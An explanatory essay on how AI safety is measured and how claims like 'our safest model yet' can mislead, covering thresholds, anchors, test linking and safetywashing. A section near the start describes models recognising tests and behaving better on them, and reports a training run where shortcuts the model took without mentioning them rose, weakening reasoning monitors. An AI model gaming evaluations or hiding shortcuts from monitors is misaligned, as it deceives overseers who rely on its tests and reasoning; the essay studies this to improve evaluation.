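A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the blog rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. A limit on a saturated test is no longer informative. A revision is suspicious when the developer makes it after seeing a bad result, and readers can recognise this only if the developer publishes the old rule, the new rule and the score under each.

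### Models that recognise tests

A fixed test also stops measuring ordinary behaviour if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test items and behaves perfectly on them, while its violation rate on everything else is v. The test then reports

measured rate = (1 − a) × v

If the model recognises 10% of the items, a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.9%, which hardly matters. If it recognises 95%, the same true rate is measured as 0.05%, and the model passes a 0.1% limit that it exceeds tenfold.

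Evaluators can't easily measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. In xAI's audits of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned being tested in 9% of cases, and xAI acknowledged that the model might have noticed without mentioning it in others. METR (2026) raised the concern that such recognition weakens the alignment results in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that awareness of tests is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its argument.

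A model's written reasoning can show what it has noticed and what it intends, but training can make this evidence less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

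Suppose a developer had promised that its model would openly discuss shortcuts in at most 5% of tasks, and the rate before training was 10%. A 61% fall would bring the rate to 3.9%, so the model would pass, even though a monitor reading its reasoning would have become less able to catch the remaining shortcuts. Google did not intend this, and it uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

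### Can anyone measure absolute risk?

Test scores are useful only as evidence about harm in the world. Defenders of marginal-risk metrics doubt that anyone can yet estimate that harm in absolute terms, because catastrophes are rare and AI models lack the well-understood parts that let engineers calculate an aircraft's reliability. A published figure such as "0.01% a year" could make a guess look like a measurement. A developer under pressure could also easily game it by adjusting a few uncertain assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit.

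The reply is that releasing a model assumes some level of risk anyway. Suppose a company expects a model to bring society $10 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the company counts a dollar of benefit the same as a dollar of harm, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%. A company that releases the model without estimating that chance is still acting as if it were below 0.1%. Writing the estimate down lets others challenge it.

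*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers define acceptable probabilities of harm, use them to help set limits on dangerous abilities, and base decisions mainly on those limits, because abilities are easier to test. This is reasonable, but linking an ability to a probability of harm remains a matter of judgement. The limits also depend on test scores and so share their problems, including weak elicitation.

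Anthropic mostly uses words instead of probabilities. In the section of its August report about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), it argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it hasn't noticed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from any such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of such misalignment without successful mitigation is 0.4%. If the phrases mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%. Both readings seem fair, but the second gives a risk about 11 times as high.

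Ratings expressed in words can still reflect a change in risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. A threshold based on the classifier's test performance would not have revealed that gap.

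In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment rating on METR's behalf. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The rating may therefore not hold for more capable models, even if the safeguards and training stay just as good.

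Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. As an invented example, suppose a review concludes "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought low and high risk equally likely beforehand should raise their probability of low risk only from 50% to 54% after the review concludes "low". A favourable result is weak evidence whenever the method would probably have produced it either way.

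The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to the company's comments. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By the time the review came out in October, people had been using some of the models for months.

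## Metrics that combine a fixed standard with a comparison

An evaluator can get some of the advantages of both absolute and relative metrics by requiring systems to meet a minimum standard before ranking them, by keeping an old model as a permanent baseline, by replacing a reference only with a safer one, or by linking tests through shared items.

### A floor before the ranking

In this design, the evaluator ranks only the systems that meet an absolute standard. The table applies a 5% limit to the three models from the opening example, all of which got worse.

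| | Rates (A, B, C) | Ranks without a floor | Ranks with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2%, 4%, 8% | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, none |
| All rates double | 4%, 8%, 16% | 1, 2, 3 | 1, none, none |
| All rates double again | 8%, 16%, 32% | 1, 2, 3 | none, none, none |

Without the floor, A's developer could advertise A as the safest model on the market in every row. The floor prevents this in the last row by leaving every model there unranked.

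The floor can use a different test from the ranking. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on several tests of AI agents. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on InjecAgent, a test of agent hijacking, it resisted only 32% of attacks. If an evaluator required at least 50% on InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B would drop out and Claude 3 Haiku, which resisted 77%, would come first. (AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so part of the small model's lead may be incompetence.)

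A floor can also disqualify a system that gives the same answer to everything. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested scored. The program would fail any requirement to recognise some of the safe records.

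Ranking the systems that pass also gives developers a reason to exceed the minimum standard, because they can still gain by ranking higher. English ambulance services had only a fixed target and gained nothing by beating it.

The objection is that somebody has to choose the floor, and developers can game it like any other absolute threshold. Chance can also decide whether a model passes. A model with a true violation rate of 4.8% would fail a 5% limit about a third of the time on a test of 1,000 prompts, and its failure would move every model below it up a place. Setting a separate floor for each hazard makes failure by chance more likely. A safe system with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent floors has only a 54% chance of passing them all.

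### An old model as a frozen anchor

An evaluator can keep one old model unchanged and run it again whenever the test or the judge changes.

| | Anchor model | Newest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 test | 4% | 2% | 0.50 |
| 2026 test | 8% | 3% | 0.38 |

The newest model improved relative to the anchor from 2025 to 2026, even though the newest models' rates alone make safety appear to have declined. The anchor is the same model in both years, so its worse rate in 2026 must be due to a harder test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that AI models suit this kind of link particularly well because every model can answer every item, which is rarely feasible with human test-takers.

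The ratio is the right comparison only if the harder test multiplies every model's rate by the same factor. If it instead added four percentage points to each rate, the 2026 model would have scored an impossible −1% on the old test. An evaluator with several anchors can check this by seeing whether every anchor's rate doubled.

Developers can withdraw a model used as an anchor, or change a hosted one without changing its name. Open-weight anchors avoid both problems because the evaluator can store a copy. To detect changes in hosted models, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing new responses with stored ones from the same model, after allowing for how much its responses normally vary.

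Anchors also become too easy to beat. Suppose the anchor has a violation rate of 60% and two new models have rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. If the judge calls a tie whenever both responses are safe or both are unsafe, the new models' win rates against the anchor are 79.90% and 79.95%. The first model breaks the standard twice as often as the second, but their win rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Test items also become too easy. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that capability benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

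Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose extending the difficulty scale when a new model falls outside its range. They measure the difficulty of each item using nine reference models, with 40 attempts per model. If a new model falls outside the range that the nine cover, a search program creates items that the new model passes about half the time. The nine models then answer those items, which places the items on the old scale. However, if the new model is far ahead of all nine, the nine may fail every new item, and the evaluator learns that the items are harder but not by how much.

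### A reference that may only tighten

A regulator can let a reference fall but never rise:

new reference = the lower of the old reference and the latest measurement

This would stop AILuminate's grades from improving when a developer withdraws a safe open model. The table shows a system whose violation rate stays at 1.2%.

| Event | Measured reference | Grade if the reference can move both ways | Grade if it can only tighten |
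|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | Good (ratio 1.2) | Good (ratio 1.2) |
| A developer withdraws a leading open model | 2.5% | Very Good (0.48) | Good (1.2) |
| Safer open models appear | 0.4% | Poor (3.0) | Poor (3.0) |
| Their developers withdraw them | 2.5% | Very Good (0.48) | Poor (3.0) |

In the second row, the tighten-only reference stays at 1.0% instead of loosening to 2.5%, so the system's grade no longer improves.

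The objection is that the rule makes lucky low readings permanent. Suppose the reference's true rate is 1.0%, and each test is equally likely to measure 0.8% or 1.2%. A single measurement is right on average. But after two tests, the lower reading is 0.8% three times out of four and 1.2% otherwise, so it averages 0.9%. In general, the minimum of several measurements is never higher than the first and is sometimes lower, so its average is below the true rate and falls further with every test.

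With a true rate of 1% and 1,000 prompts per test, the lowest of ten readings averages about 0.55%. A system as safe as the reference would then have a ratio of 1.8 and a grade of Fair. With 12,000 prompts, the lowest reading averages about 0.86%, and the system keeps its grade of Good. A regulator can reduce the bias further by tightening the reference only when the whole plausible range of the new measurement is below the old value. Under this rule, five violations in 1,000 responses would not lower a 1.0% reference, because the true rate could still be about 1.2%.

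The rule has two other weaknesses. Since AILuminate uses the second-lowest rate, two small models that refused everything would permanently fix the reference at 0%, making the ratio impossible to calculate. Companies would also have more reason to hold back a very safe small model, because its effect on their larger models' grades would be permanent. Bevan and Hood described this ratchet effect in English hospitals.

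### Linking tests through shared items

Once the test changes, an evaluator can use a tighten-only reference only by converting old scores to the new test's scale. Schools and universities face the same problem when they replace exam questions each year. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains the usual solution, in which two groups take different tests that share some items. The evaluator uses the shared items to measure how much the groups differ, and attributes the rest of the score gap to the tests.

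| | Shared items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 2025 test | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| New model, 2026 test | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Both models broke the standard on 4% of the items that were not shared, but on the shared items the old model's rate was 3% and the new model's was 1.5%. The old model's rate on the other 2025 items was therefore 4/3 of its rate on the shared ones. If the same ratio holds for the new model, it would have broken the standard on 1.5% × 4/3, or 2%, of the other 2025 items. That is half the old model's rate on those items and half the new model's own rate on the new items, so the new model is about twice as safe and the new items are about twice as hard.

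A developer can game the link by training on the shared items. If the training cut the new model's rate on them to 0.3%, its estimated rate on the other 2025 items would fall to 0.4%, even if the model were no safer on anything else. Moses raises a related concern about exams, saying that test-takers shouldn't be able to recognise a separate set of anchor questions because they may not try as hard on them.

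The traditional advice is to share at least 20 items, or 20% of the test. Twenty items can be enough for an exam on which people get many questions wrong, but a model with a 1% violation rate would average only 0.2 violations on 20 items. Even on 2,000 items, it would average only about 20 violations, with a standard error of more than four.

Linked scores are interchangeable only if both tests are highly reliable and measure the same thing under the same conditions. The ACT and SAT, two American university admissions tests, don't meet this standard. The conversion between their scores differs for women and men, largely because mathematics counts for more in the SAT. Moses cites a recommendation to align two tests only if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.866, the level at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other.

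Many safety tests would fail this check. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 56 benchmarks run on 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests. But both were negatively correlated with a test that gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, so putting all eight tests on one scale would lose much of the information.

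Errors also build up when each test is linked only to the one before. If each link has an independent error of 5%, the error after ten links is 5% × √10, or about 16%. Scores can therefore drift even if every model stays the same, whereas under a no-worse-than rule they drift because the models change. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's designers linked each new version to four old ones, so the result depended less on any single link.

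### A scale with no level that means "safe"

The Epoch Capabilities Index links tests on a larger scale. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken several of them as the links. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

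Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 50% on the easier one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Q scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, so its capability is ten points above the first benchmark's difficulty and ten points below the second's. Model R scores 73% on the harder benchmark, which puts it ten points above that benchmark's difficulty and 30 points ahead of P, although P and R were never run on the same benchmark. The index can therefore compare models from different years even after the old benchmarks have become too easy.

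As with Arena's ratings, only differences affect the predictions, so Epoch AI had to choose a scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and warns that a model's value may shift slightly when other models get new results. The index is therefore a relative metric by the definition used here.

An evaluator could build a safety index in the same way, but a value of 150 would mean only "as safe as the model we placed at 150". To decide whether that is safe enough, the evaluator would have to translate it into results on particular tests. Epoch AI publishes curves that do this for capability. A regulator could use a similar curve for safety to find the index value that corresponds to answering 1% of harmful requests, but the standard would then be the 1% rate.

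Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its index value predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the statistical model, as with IQ. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four skills instead of one. The case for several numbers is at least as strong for safety, since a model can get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones.

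### Safetywashing

A model's safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They combined the results of a few dozen models on standard capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 70% of the variation between chat models. They then calculated its correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

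About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues treated as a measure of alignment with human preferences. The conference version of the paper gives these figures for chat models:

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 0.80 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 0.29 |
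| HarmBench, direct requests (refusing to help with harm) | 0.08 |
| WMDP (lacking knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.86 |

More capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on WMDP, so a developer could make its latest model look safer or more dangerous by choosing which benchmark to report. Ren and colleagues note that these correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks they chose.

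Later research has found similar problems in newer models. Desai and colleagues report that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so they may be presenting better reasoning as reduced bias.

Ren and colleagues want developers to claim a safety improvement only if safety improves more than the capability gain would explain. They also want new safety benchmarks to be published with their correlations with capability, and prefer tests designed to be unrelated to capability. They point out that image recognition researchers had proposed measures that adjusted for capability, but that later work moved away from them.

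An evaluator can adjust for capability by predicting each model's safety score from its capability score and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. Suppose the expected safety score among existing models is 40 plus half the capability score.

| Model | Capability | Expected safety | Actual safety | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's old model | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Developer's new model | 90 | 85 | 82 | −3 |
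| Small model | 20 | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The developer can truthfully report a 12-point gain in safety. But models usually gain 15 points from a similar increase in capability, so the adjusted score gives no sign that the developer's safety work contributed anything extra. This score is useful to someone deciding which safety research to fund.

The adjusted score is less useful to someone choosing a model. The small model has the best adjusted score but the worst actual score, so its users would get the most unsafe responses. Users still benefit when an improvement comes from capability, for example when a model gives less harmful medical advice because it knows more medicine. But the same capability may make the model more useful to someone building a weapon, and neither safety score in the table would show that.

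The adjusted score is also a relative metric, because adding other models can change the expected safety score. A developer can raise the adjusted score by testing capability badly. If weak testing lowered the new model's capability score from 90 to 70, its expected safety score would fall to 75 and its adjusted score would rise from −3 to +7.

Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted agent-safety scores for performance on two knowledge tests. AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, so AgentHarm seems to measure something besides knowledge. But this doesn't show that it measures safety in general, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure willingness to help with harmful requests. The estimate is also uncertain, since with only 19 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

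### Checking a claim such as "our safest model yet"

| How the claim can mislead | Sign to look for | Figure to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The reference got worse, or every model did | The developer gives only a rank, ratio or win rate | Raw counts for every model: violations and responses tested |
| The developer chose a weak reference | The list of competitors is short or has changed since the last release | Results for every model on a list fixed before testing |
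| One unusual model or a group of near-copies decides the result | The claim uses an average or a rank | The result recomputed with each comparator left out |
| Small losses add up over several releases | The developer compares only with its previous model | The same test run on a much older model |
| The test became easier or the judge more lenient | The test or judge has a new version | An old model's score under both versions |
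| The developer published the best of many variants | The lead is small, and the developer tested privately | The number of variants, and a retest on new prompts |
| The model learned or recognised the test | It does much better on old prompts than on new ones | Its violation rate on unpublished prompts |
| The model refuses more of everything | The developer reports only harmful requests | The share of harmless requests it refuses |
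| The judge favours one model | The judge comes from one of the competing developers | Its error rate for each model, checked against human labels |
| A good average hides a dangerous category | There is one overall score | The violation rate for each hazard |
| The model only became more capable | The gains are on tests of knowledge or reasoning | The gain expected from capability alone |
| The baseline already includes dangerous models | The developer says the model "adds little risk" | The added risk over a dated, pre-AI baseline |

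Raw counts are the most useful of these figures, because a reader can calculate rates, ratios and differences from them and judge whether a gap could be due to chance.

If the list of comparators is fixed in advance, for example as "the five most widely used models on 1 January", the developer can't drop a competitor that turns out to do better. If a model on the list becomes unavailable, the developer should report the gap instead of quietly substituting another.

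Leaving out each comparator in turn shows whether the claim depends on one of them. Suppose a developer's model has a violation rate of 4%, and five competitors have rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 30%. The competitors' average is 8%, so the developer can advertise half as many violations as the average competitor. Without the 30% model, the average falls to 2.5%, and the developer's model has 60% more violations than average. Leaving out any other competitor instead raises the average above 9%, so the claim depends entirely on including the 30% model.

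The same check works for research findings. In their first seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising safe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. It ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when they left out one developer's models at a time, so even the larger group was too small to settle whether the two abilities are related.
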